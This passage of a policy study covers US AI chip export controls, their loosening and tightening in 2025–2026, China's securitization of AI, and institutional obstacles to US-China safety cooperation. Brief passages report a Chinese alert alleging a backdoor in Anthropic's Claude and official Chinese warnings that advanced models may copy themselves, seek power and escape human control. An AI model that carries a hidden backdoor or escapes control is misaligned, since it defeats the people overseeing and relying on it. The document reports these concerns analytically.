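The chip rules had not covered remote use either. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy H200s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

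BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power to companies that are based in Macau or a D:5 country or have a parent company there. The rule controls the chips based on how the data centre will use them, and does not call the rental itself an export. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

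"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. A Malaysian data centre that reserves 1,000 H200s (15.8 million TPP) for a Chinese laboratory is covered, but one that reserves 700 (11.1 million TPP) is not. BIS counts data centres that share work as one system but apparently does not add together separate ones, so a customer could try to stay under the threshold by spreading its rentals across several.

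A cluster at the threshold could train a smaller model in months but would take years to train one of the largest. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train its V3 model, which would take about five months on 760 of those chips. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations needs some thirty times as much computation and would take more than twelve years on the same chips.

The licence requirement also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale. Foreign equipment containing American chips does not get the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, because it judged them less dangerous.

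BIS also now requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American parents do not need a licence if the seller files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. The Associated Press reported that Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia, and that Malaysia was looking into whether chips had left the country.

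BIS has removed some of the ways chipmakers and packagers could overcome the presumption that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. The change applies to designers in countries that need licences for AI chips, which probably now include Singapore and Malaysia.

| Provision | Timing |
|---|---|
| Licences for new chip transfers to data centres serving companies from D:5 countries or Macau | From November 19, 2026 |
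| Licences for data centres already serving such companies | By February 17, 2027 |
| Licences for the five added countries | From November 19, 2026 |
| Narrower rules for chipmakers and packagers | From November 19, 2026 |
| Qualifying shipments already on their way | 30-day allowance |
| Public comments | Until January 19, 2027 |

The 2018 act allows BIS to put the rule into force before hearing comments, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over earlier rentals to Chinese companies, because BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about their legal status. BIS also dropped the control on model weights when it formally ended the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025.

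### Who owns the policy

Commerce has the legal power to write these rules, and it issued the November rule under its own name. But BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies seldom describe their own rules this way, and the wording reads like a disclaimer.

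The rule followed a long quarrel over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on November 5, but that Lutnick and Kessler held it up. At the November meeting, Bessent, Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wanted the controls, while Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war with China. Caputo and Curi relied on six unnamed sources, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The Associated Press reported that Trump later acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

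BIS's leaders resisted this control, although policy feedback would predict that an agency whose budget depends on export controls would push hardest for more of them. In the same year, they asked Congress to more than double their enforcement staff. The pressure came from departments whose budgets depended less on export controls, which suggests that conviction about China, or alarm over the Megaspeed scandal, mattered more than bureaucratic interest. The episode also shows how much depends on the president. If Trump can have other departments write a Commerce rule within eleven days, he could probably also overrule Commerce to loosen controls, and case-by-case review gives him licences to offer Beijing.

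### The reasons and the evidence

Officials give two main reasons for the controls. The first is military. In the November rule, BIS argues that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. The second is to keep the US ahead in AI. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

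The Cairo Review's essay disputes the military argument for the controls. It describes the companies building China's best models as civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, and finds it implausible that any military-linked firm would send sensitive data to a cloud service abroad. But Chinese military researchers do use language models. In 2024, several published a paper on an intelligence tool they had built from Meta's Llama, which anyone could download. That supports the officials' worry about military use, but it also weakens the case for chip controls, which do little to stop an army from adapting a small model that already exists.

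On whether the controls protect the American lead, critics point to DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models came close to the best American ones in late 2024 and early 2025. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that the October 2022 rule allowed, so its success shows more about the gap in that rule than about what a tight control would do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, argued in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Liang's remark is better evidence than Clark's, because it worked against his company's image, while Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and lobbies for the controls.

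Chinese chipmakers have not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres in Malaysia, which they would hardly do if they could get enough good chips at home. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed alone.

This is evidence that the controls limit China's computing power. An effect on Chinese AI is harder to show. Chinese laboratories remain some months behind the American leaders, but they were behind before 2022 and also have less money. Scarcity may have pushed them towards more efficient methods. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, worked around the H800's slow links.

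The controls also help Huawei by removing Nvidia, its strongest competitor, from the Chinese market. Nvidia has long argued that selling China weaker chips keeps it dependent on American technology, and Caputo and Curi report that the company largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick. According to a Cairo Review essay, Eric Schmidt, whose commission had recommended joint controls on chipmaking machines, now more or less concedes that the controls have failed. The essay estimates the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, without explaining the figure. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that controls on Chinese customers had reduced the market value of the affected American suppliers by about $130 billion.

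Weak enforcement makes it harder to tell whether the controls work. Former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). Supporters of the controls can therefore blame smuggling for any Chinese advance and ask for another rule, while citing any Chinese shortage as a reason to keep the existing ones.

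## How hard have the controls been to reverse?

The second Trump administration loosened or shelved controls five times between May 2025 and June 2026, even though officials should find them hard to loosen if success and failure can both justify them. Under path dependence, loosening should also be rare, contested and short-lived. Opponents did fight most of these decisions, but with little success. Where a loosening failed to have its intended effect, the main obstacle was in Beijing.

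### The worldwide chip rule

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping Biden's worldwide licensing rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The change relaxed the treatment of third countries but not of China. The same day, BIS warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips and against letting American chips train Chinese models.

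Before the formal repeal in November 2026, BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the old rule stayed in the federal code, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies were making "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply.

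Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO whether the press release counted as a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send Congress each new rule before it takes effect, and Congress can then use a fast procedure to strike it down. Commerce replied that it had only announced the start of a process. GAO disagreed in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026). It found that a blanket instruction not to enforce the licensing rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress, and that the licensing rule was still legally in effect. The finding changed little in practice, because Commerce did not resume enforcement and striking down its policy would have required either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

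When BIS repealed most of Biden's rule, it kept an exception that lets companies send controlled chips abroad for development and manufacturing without a licence, as Morrison Foerster points out. Firms had probably arranged supply chains around it. The five countries on which BIS imposed new licence requirements would also have faced restrictions under Biden's rule. The administration rebuilt part of what it had dropped. The old policy seems to have influenced this, but the smuggling that had worried Biden's officials was also a real problem.

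### Two chips for China

The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and promised in July to license them again. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued, as the company usually does, for keeping China dependent on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the reversal to trade talks in which Washington wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets.

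Security experts and former officials, some from Trump's first administration, protested in a letter to Lutnick. They called the decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered the American lead in AI, but the administration went ahead with it.

Beijing did more to stop the sales. Lutnick had told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of any Nvidia chip. The insult is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Chinese regulators had also questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, and the ban protected Huawei.

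In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. The January move to case-by-case review, as the Bureau of Industry and Security set it out, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have drawn the line around products that already existed. The seller must meet several conditions:

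- Exports must not delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity that those customers need.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number that the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has sold 400,000 H200s at home, it can send up to 200,000.
- An independent American laboratory must check samples before export.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the seller must list remote users from China and several other countries.

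The cap will stop growing once American customers move to newer chips. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in China than for one in Singapore.

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). If all ten bought the maximum, they would receive 750,000 AI chips, nearly four times as many as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. In July 2026 an American trade official said "very few" had been delivered to China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

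American law made this loosening easy, but lifting the restriction did not bring back the trade it had stopped. After three years of controls, Chinese chipmakers had grown used to less American competition, and any buyer of H200s had to consider that Washington might cut off supplies again by letter. The controls had also reinforced Beijing's effort to build its own chip industry, which began long before 2022.

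### Two quick retreats

The affiliates rule, which extended controls to companies at least half owned by certain listed firms, came out on September 30, 2025. China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths in early October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, each government suspended its measure for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the American suspension, but only until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the wider truce. A short extension also lets Washington threaten to bring the rule back.

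Lutnick's licence requirement for Anthropic's two models lasted eighteen days before a deal that did not involve Beijing ended it, and Anthropic restored general access on July 1, 2026. The requirement probably ended sooner because, unlike the chip controls, it had cut off paying customers in the United States and allied countries overnight.

### Who pushed back

Congress objected mostly through oversight. In March, Warren and ten other Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026), which would have revived the affiliates rule by striking down its suspension. In April, supporters used a petition, which needs thirty senators, to move the resolution from committee to the Senate's calendar. It had not become law by November, when BIS extended the suspension. In July, Warren invoked a statute to demand the administration's records on chip enforcement, according to the Senate Banking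 Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). As Xi arrived in Washington that September, she and other Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

Republicans who favour tight controls seem to prefer new legislation to rebuking the president. In June, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a bill to speed up decisions about the Entity List (Ripon Advance, *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List*, 2026). The bill would speed up removals as well as additions.

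The bill addressed a kind of loosening that required no new rule. By November 2026 Commerce had not added a company to the Entity List for more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. They also cite a report that officials had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms. Every department must agree to remove a company, but nothing obliges Commerce to add one. The list stayed the same while Chinese companies set up new firms and suppliers that it did not name, which Thelen and Mahoney call drift.

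According to Curi and Caputo, White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce to act on Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025, and Kessler answered that it was a decision for the secretary. Commerce filed its extension of the affiliates suspension on the afternoon of November 5, 2026, the same day Bessent reportedly challenged Lutnick about Megaspeed in the Situation Room. One part of the administration was therefore prolonging a concession to Beijing while another was demanding tougher treatment of a suspected smuggler. A week later, Bessent told reporters that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

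Huang had meanwhile resigned after revelations about his relationship with a Megaspeed employee, according to CNN reporting cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The new chip rule followed within days. The scandal and the cabinet quarrel probably did more to bring about the rule than any procedure in export law, since those procedures had allowed a year of inaction. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the "first good-faith effort to actually close loopholes" in eighteen months.

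Bessent then declined to add restrictions, saying on his return from Asia that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The January loosening of controls on H200s therefore survived even after the officials who favoured tougher controls had won.

### Kept, reworded or dropped

A change of party is a more direct test of whether a rule will be abolished than of whether it will be loosened. The table lists the main measures that one administration began and another inherited. "Reworded" covers offices and policies that continued under a new name or on changed terms.

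| Measure | Begun under | What the next administration did | Position in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Trump | Biden based his chip controls on it | In force | Kept |
| Wider CFIUS powers, 2018 | Trump | Biden used them | In force, with a faster track planned for trusted investors | Kept |
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018 | Trump | Biden merged it into a larger office | The larger office continues | Reworded |
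| Entity List controls on Huawei, 2019 | Trump | Biden maintained them | In force | Kept |
| China chip licences, 2022 and 2023 | Biden | Trump eased the review of H200-class chips | Licence still required | Reworded |
| Licences for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, 2023 | Biden | Trump's officials confirmed them | In force | Kept |
| Executive order on safe AI, 2023 | Biden | Trump revoked it | Gone | Dropped |
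| AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Biden | Trump's officials renamed it CAISI | Testing models | Reworded |
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI, 2023 | Biden | Trump signed them into law | In force, with wider limits proposed | Kept |
| NSM-25, 2024 | Biden | Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 | NSPM-11 in force | Reworded |
| Worldwide chip and model licensing, January 2025 | Biden | Trump's officials stopped enforcing it | Mostly repealed | Dropped |

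Five of the eleven measures survived largely intact, four continued in another form and two disappeared. Trump ended those two, in practice, within fifteen months of their introduction. Neither was aimed mainly at China. The 2023 order dealt largely with American developers and agencies, and the worldwide rule would have restricted chip sales to friendly countries such as India and Switzerland. Every measure aimed mainly at China remains in place, as do the laws behind them. Path dependence would explain this pattern, but so would agreement between Republicans and Democrats about China.

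The H200 decision separates these explanations a little better, because a president wanted to weaken a China control that was already three years old. The rule came about five weeks after the announcement, which counts against the idea that controls become harder to loosen with age. One reason it happened so quickly is that the 2018 act's exemption from prior public comment covers loosening as well as tightening. BIS used the exemption for both the H200 rule and the suspension of the affiliates rule.

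Trump left the licence requirement in place and changed only how officials judge applications. A successor could restore the presumption of denial just as quickly, with the agency, control list and licensing staff already there to apply it. Repealing the statute would take a majority in both houses, and the members of Congress most active on this subject have been asking for tighter controls.

### Loosening for trade

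Trump's officials justified each loosening of the chip controls on commercial or diplomatic grounds. They cited innovation and relations with partner countries when they dropped the worldwide rule, and American leadership in AI when they eased H200 sales. They suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for relief from Chinese controls on rare earths. The government also stood to earn a share of Nvidia's sales.

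None of these decisions came with a Chinese commitment on AI safety. The H200 rule's safeguards include laboratory tests of a chip's speed and memory, and customer checks meant to keep unauthorised users off the hardware, but neither involves testing what a Chinese company's models can do. AI safety was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but the US trade representative said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip controls, according to Stan. The military AI understanding at Shenzhen in November came three days after Washington had tightened the chip rules.

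Export controls are therefore negotiable, at least for a president who wants a trade deal. It is harder to judge whether they could be traded for a safety commitment, since neither government is known to have proposed such an exchange. An exchange could follow the form of the affiliates truce, with each side suspending a named measure for a fixed period and able to restore it if the other breaks its word. The truce worked partly because each government could see whether the other's rule was in force. A promise to test models for dangerous abilities would be much harder to check from abroad.

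## How did China build AI into its own security institutions?

Trading export controls for safety commitments would also depend on what Beijing could suspend or promise. China has its own export licences, purchasing bans and security reviews, and its officials treat AI as part of national security, whose first priority they define as keeping the Communist Party in power.

### From an industrial plan to regime security

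In its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to seize the initiative (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It aimed for China to match the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some fields by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

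Most of the plan is industrial policy, with tax breaks, industrial parks and AI for hospitals and courts. Officials admitted that the country lagged in high-end chips, and they invited foreign companies to open AI laboratories in China. They also wanted AI to detect changes in the public's mood early enough for the authorities to act, and described it as irreplaceable for keeping society stable. The Pentagon's strategies of the time did not include that aim.

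The plan also has a section on military-civil fusion, the policy of moving technology and people between civilian organisations and the armed forces. It called for universities, companies and military research units to stay in regular contact, share standards and laboratories, and bring civilian researchers into defence projects. Local governments then wrote their own plans, including the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, which CSET, a Georgetown University centre, has translated. Such plans show what officials wanted but reveal little about how much technology changed hands. American officials nevertheless cited the policy as a reason to distrust civilian Chinese firms, since outsiders can't easily tell which of them work for the army. Chinese officials have the same difficulty with American laboratories that hold Pentagon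 contracts.

Xi had set out the doctrine behind much of this, the "holistic approach to national security," in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new National Security Commission. *China's National Security in the New Era*, a 2025 government white paper, lists twenty domains that the approach covers, from food and finance to the deep sea, AI and data. Political security, meaning the Party's hold on power and the socialist system, comes first, and officials must keep risks in other domains from turning into political ones. Under this doctrine, a chatbot that gives the wrong answer about Party history is a security problem, and so is a stolen model.

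The government also treats economic development as part of security, and the Chinese text of the white paper calls a lack of development the greatest insecurity. An official can therefore defend either a subsidy for AI companies or a restriction on them as a security measure. The government accuses other countries of "over-securitization" and denies doing it itself, but little falls outside its list of twenty security domains, which officials can extend.

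In May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the commission that called in one sentence for maintaining political security and improving the security governance of data and AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023). By then the system reached local Party committees across the country. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which answers to both the Party and the government, handles the daily work for AI services. It began as an online censor and now also reviews network equipment and exports of important data, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*.

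*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made Chinese officials worry about ideological control as well as about falling behind. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring chatbot developers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final rules, issued in July, required developers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted models not available to the public. Companies whose public services could sway opinion still have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

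The word counts by Guo and Zhang fit this picture. In their Chinese texts, the words best connected to other well-connected words concern generated content and its labelling, while in the American texts they are education, employment and finance. The link they found between *anquan* and "stability" is weaker than it looks, because "stability" fell within only 135 of their fifteen-word windows, meaning it appeared about nine times in all.

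Washington mostly describes AI as a field in which it must defend its lead against a named rival. Beijing's first concern is protecting the Party's rule from threats at home and abroad. This difference probably affects what kinds of safety cooperation each side could accept. Chinese officials might agree to safety tests that slowed both countries' laboratories but still refuse to let foreigners examine how Chinese models handle political questions.

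### How much the centre controls

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) applied the Copenhagen School's framework to official Chinese statements on AI. Zeng concluded that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological weakness and concern for the regime's survival made the message persuasive, and rivalry with the United States strengthened it. Zeng also warned that the approach could turn China's AI industry inward and damage it. Official statements are better evidence of what leaders wanted people to believe than of whether people believed it.

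In a 2022 book, Zeng added that economic motives had shaped Chinese AI policy more than security ones, and that the national plan largely scaled up projects local governments had already begun. Forsyth, reviewing the book for a US Air Force journal (*Book Review*), fairly objected that this explains where the policy came from, but that Beijing may still direct it now. Forsyth's second objection was that only a unified government can securitize an issue, so Zeng could not also call the Chinese state fragmented. This is less convincing, because a central government that could simply command its provinces and companies would have little need to persuade them.

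In *China's AI Development Trajectory*, Bartley (2025) argues that Beijing took firmer control of chips and computing power from about 2022, when Washington cut off the best chips. His article is a short commentary based on policy documents and earlier studies. Before 2022, he says, Beijing set the goals and let local governments compete to meet them, which worked while Chinese companies could buy foreign chips. China had aimed to make 70% of its semiconductors at home by 2025, but made about 30% in 2024. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local officials for reckless investment in strategic industries.

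Some of Bartley's evidence predates the American controls. One of the two ministry documents he cites for central coordination dates from July 2021, fifteen months before the first chip rule, and Beijing set the 70% target in 2015. The controls seem to have sped up a policy that already existed. Xi's complaint suggests that local governments were still acting independently three years later. Wu (2025) similarly finds that they remain central to carrying out and experimenting with Chinese AI policy, and that technology companies increasingly regulate AI alongside the state.

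### China's own controls

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. The commerce ministry licenses exports of goods and technology with military uses under the law, much as BIS does. The law also lets the government retaliate against any country it judges to be abusing export controls against China. Separate rules cover algorithms and data.

| Chinese control | Began | Shortly before | What Beijing did later |
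|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to export recommendation algorithms | August 2020 | Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business | Agreed in 2025 that ByteDance could license TikTok's algorithm |
| Security reviews of large data transfers abroad | September 2022 | China passed its Data Security Law in 2021 | Raised the thresholds in March 2024 |
| Licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | August 2023 | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking tools | Banned sales to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025 |
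| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Trump raised tariffs | Kept the licences in the truce of late 2025 |
| Licences for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Announced October 2025 | BIS issued its affiliates rule | Suspended the rule before it took effect |

China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, one day after BIS extended its controls on memory and chipmaking tools, which makes the ban the clearest direct reply to an American chip rule. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for some rare earths in response to American tariffs. The licences had more effect than the gallium ban, because carmakers and weapons manufacturers need magnets that contain these metals and China refines most of the world's supply.

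The commerce ministry's October 2025 rule copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad and went further. A foreign product would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. Officials would also have reviewed case by case any sale for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Beijing gave up little by suspending the rule, since no trade yet depended on it. The affiliates rule that BIS suspended in return had already restricted American exports for about six weeks.

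Other measures limit what Chinese buyers may purchase. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration barred operators of key infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron, after a security review whose findings it did not publish. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects. Together with the blocks on Nvidia's H20 and H200, these orders guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Those companies now have a commercial reason to want American chips kept out, even if Washington lifts all its export controls.

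### The alert about Claude

According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the China National Vulnerability Database, a register of software flaws, issued an alert in 2026 about what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal protections. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, gives no technical details, so the account doesn't establish whether there was a flaw or, if there was, whether it was deliberate.

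Alibaba had other reasons for the ban. It develops a competing family of models, Qwen, and Anthropic had barred majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies from its services in September 2025. But a government warning also puts pressure on a large Chinese company to act. Within the same year, the Pentagon had designated Claude a supply chain risk for reasons unrelated to China.

Chinese rules limit whom an engineer may tell about such a flaw. Under a 2021 regulation, nobody may give unpublished details of a software vulnerability to foreigners other than the product's maker. An Alibaba engineer could therefore report a flaw in Claude to Anthropic, but not to CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Officials wrote the regulation to keep foreigners from learning about vulnerabilities, before anyone had proposed a channel for AI incidents. They would probably have to make an exception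 for such a channel.

### Official worry about AI itself

Chinese officials have long written about AI that escapes control. In the 2017 plan they wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and proposed that countries work together to study what they called robot alienation. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that raised the possibility of AI copying itself, acquiring resources and seeking power over people. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and warned of several catastrophic risks, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics*. Companies do not have to follow either version.

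Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, to AI safety. According to Xiao, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that is "always under human control". Xi's security commission had approved guidelines for a national system of risk monitoring and early warning in May 2023, and the similarity is probably not a coincidence. Chinese officials seem to be adding the danger of uncontrolled AI to systems that the Party built to counter political threats. AI safety therefore gets staff and high-level attention, but it is handled by people whose main task is protecting the Party.

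China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai the same month, with 29 member countries and no major Western democracy, as Roytburg reported. Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that countries must not use safety as a pretext for denying technology to others. According to Xiao, some in Washington see the organisation as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, an Australian commentary, argues that Beijing's diplomacy is largely self-serving and aims to help China catch up in AI and spread illiberal values. Beijing clearly has an interest in looking responsible, but that doesn't prove Xi's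 worry about control is insincere.

Two statements from November 2026 were aimed more at a Chinese audience. The state planning agency, the NDRC, announced that China would speed up AI legislation. In *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that humanity's survival could be at stake. The warning is a macrosecuritizing move in Buzan and Wæver's terms, and officials read *Qiushi* for guidance.

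It is unclear whether China will pass a general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it. In a May 2025 white paper, the government again promised to speed up work on AI laws. It has enacted a narrower measure, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that commits the state to monitoring AI risks and has been in force since January 2026. Chinese developers still have more binding duties about what their chatbots say than about the risk of losing control of their strongest models.

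### Would Beijing find it easier to change course?

The American comparison relied on changes of ruling party, which China does not have. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) divides Chinese technology policy since 1949 into three periods: military industry until 1978, market reform until 2012, and "comprehensive securitization" since then. The Communist Party governed throughout, so one-party rule allows large changes of direction, but both changes came with a new leader. In 2018 Xi had the limit on presidential terms abolished, which leaves no fixed date for a successor to review a doctrine that bears his name.

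Beijing has often moved quickly on smaller matters. It softened the chatbot rules within three months, eased the data rules after eighteen months, and suspended the October 2025 rare-earth rule within about a month. No court or legislature obstructed these changes. By contrast, American officials took eighteen months to repeal a chip rule they had already stopped enforcing, and GAO found that they had broken the law in the process.

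The same absence of opposition can let a bad policy continue. Xi kept China's zero-Covid policy for about a year after most countries had given up strict controls, then ended it within weeks in December 2022. Few people in China could safely have argued in public for ending it sooner. Pierson's point that politics has no price signal to expose mistakes matters more where critics also stay quiet. Officials also have a reason to be too strict, since they risk their careers by letting a dangerous foreign product through but seldom by being overcautious.

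China's support for its chip industry has been similarly persistent. The government set up its national chip fund in 2014. Investigators detained several of the fund's managers on suspicion of corruption in 2022, but in 2024 the government created the fund's third and largest phase. American export controls gave it a strong reason to continue, so the fund's survival doesn't prove that vested interests sustained it. But Chinese chipmakers, and the local governments that have invested in them, would oppose any return to dependence on Nvidia.

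Beijing has bargained over export licences, rare earths and even TikTok's algorithm, which the government had specifically protected. But it declares in the white paper that China will never trade away its core interests, and it puts state power first among them. Washington could more easily get Beijing to suspend a licensing rule than to give access to the systems that the Cyberspace Administration uses to control information. A safety agreement on dangerous biology or runaway agents would not have to involve those systems, unless checking it required foreign inspectors to examine Chinese models as a whole.

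## How could these institutions block or slow a safety agreement?

Six kinds of obstacle could block or slow even a narrow agreement, such as one on biological weapons or runaway AI agents. A law may forbid the contact. The agency in charge may have a different job. The necessary information may be secret. Politicians may lose more at home by signing than by refusing. One side may demand something else first, such as chips. Either side may suspect that the other is proposing safety rules to hold it back. Washington and Beijing have tried so little cooperation on AI that the best-documented cases of these obstacles mostly come from space, nuclear weapons and basic science.

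### Legal bars

In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to that year's budget law. It barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, and from hosting Chinese visitors (Aerospace Corporation, 2025). The clause expires with each budget law, but Congress has kept renewing it, most recently in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. It applies even when no money changes hands. Projects that include a third country are generally allowed, according to Caltech's guidance for its researchers, *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*.

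The Wolf Amendment lets NASA work with China if it consults the FBI, certifies that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology, and notifies Congress thirty days ahead. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that the law has stalled talks between the two space agencies anyway. But NASA has used the exception for narrow purposes, such as exchanging orbital data with its Chinese counterpart in early 2021 so that their spacecraft around Mars would not collide. A channel for reporting AI incidents would serve a similar purpose.

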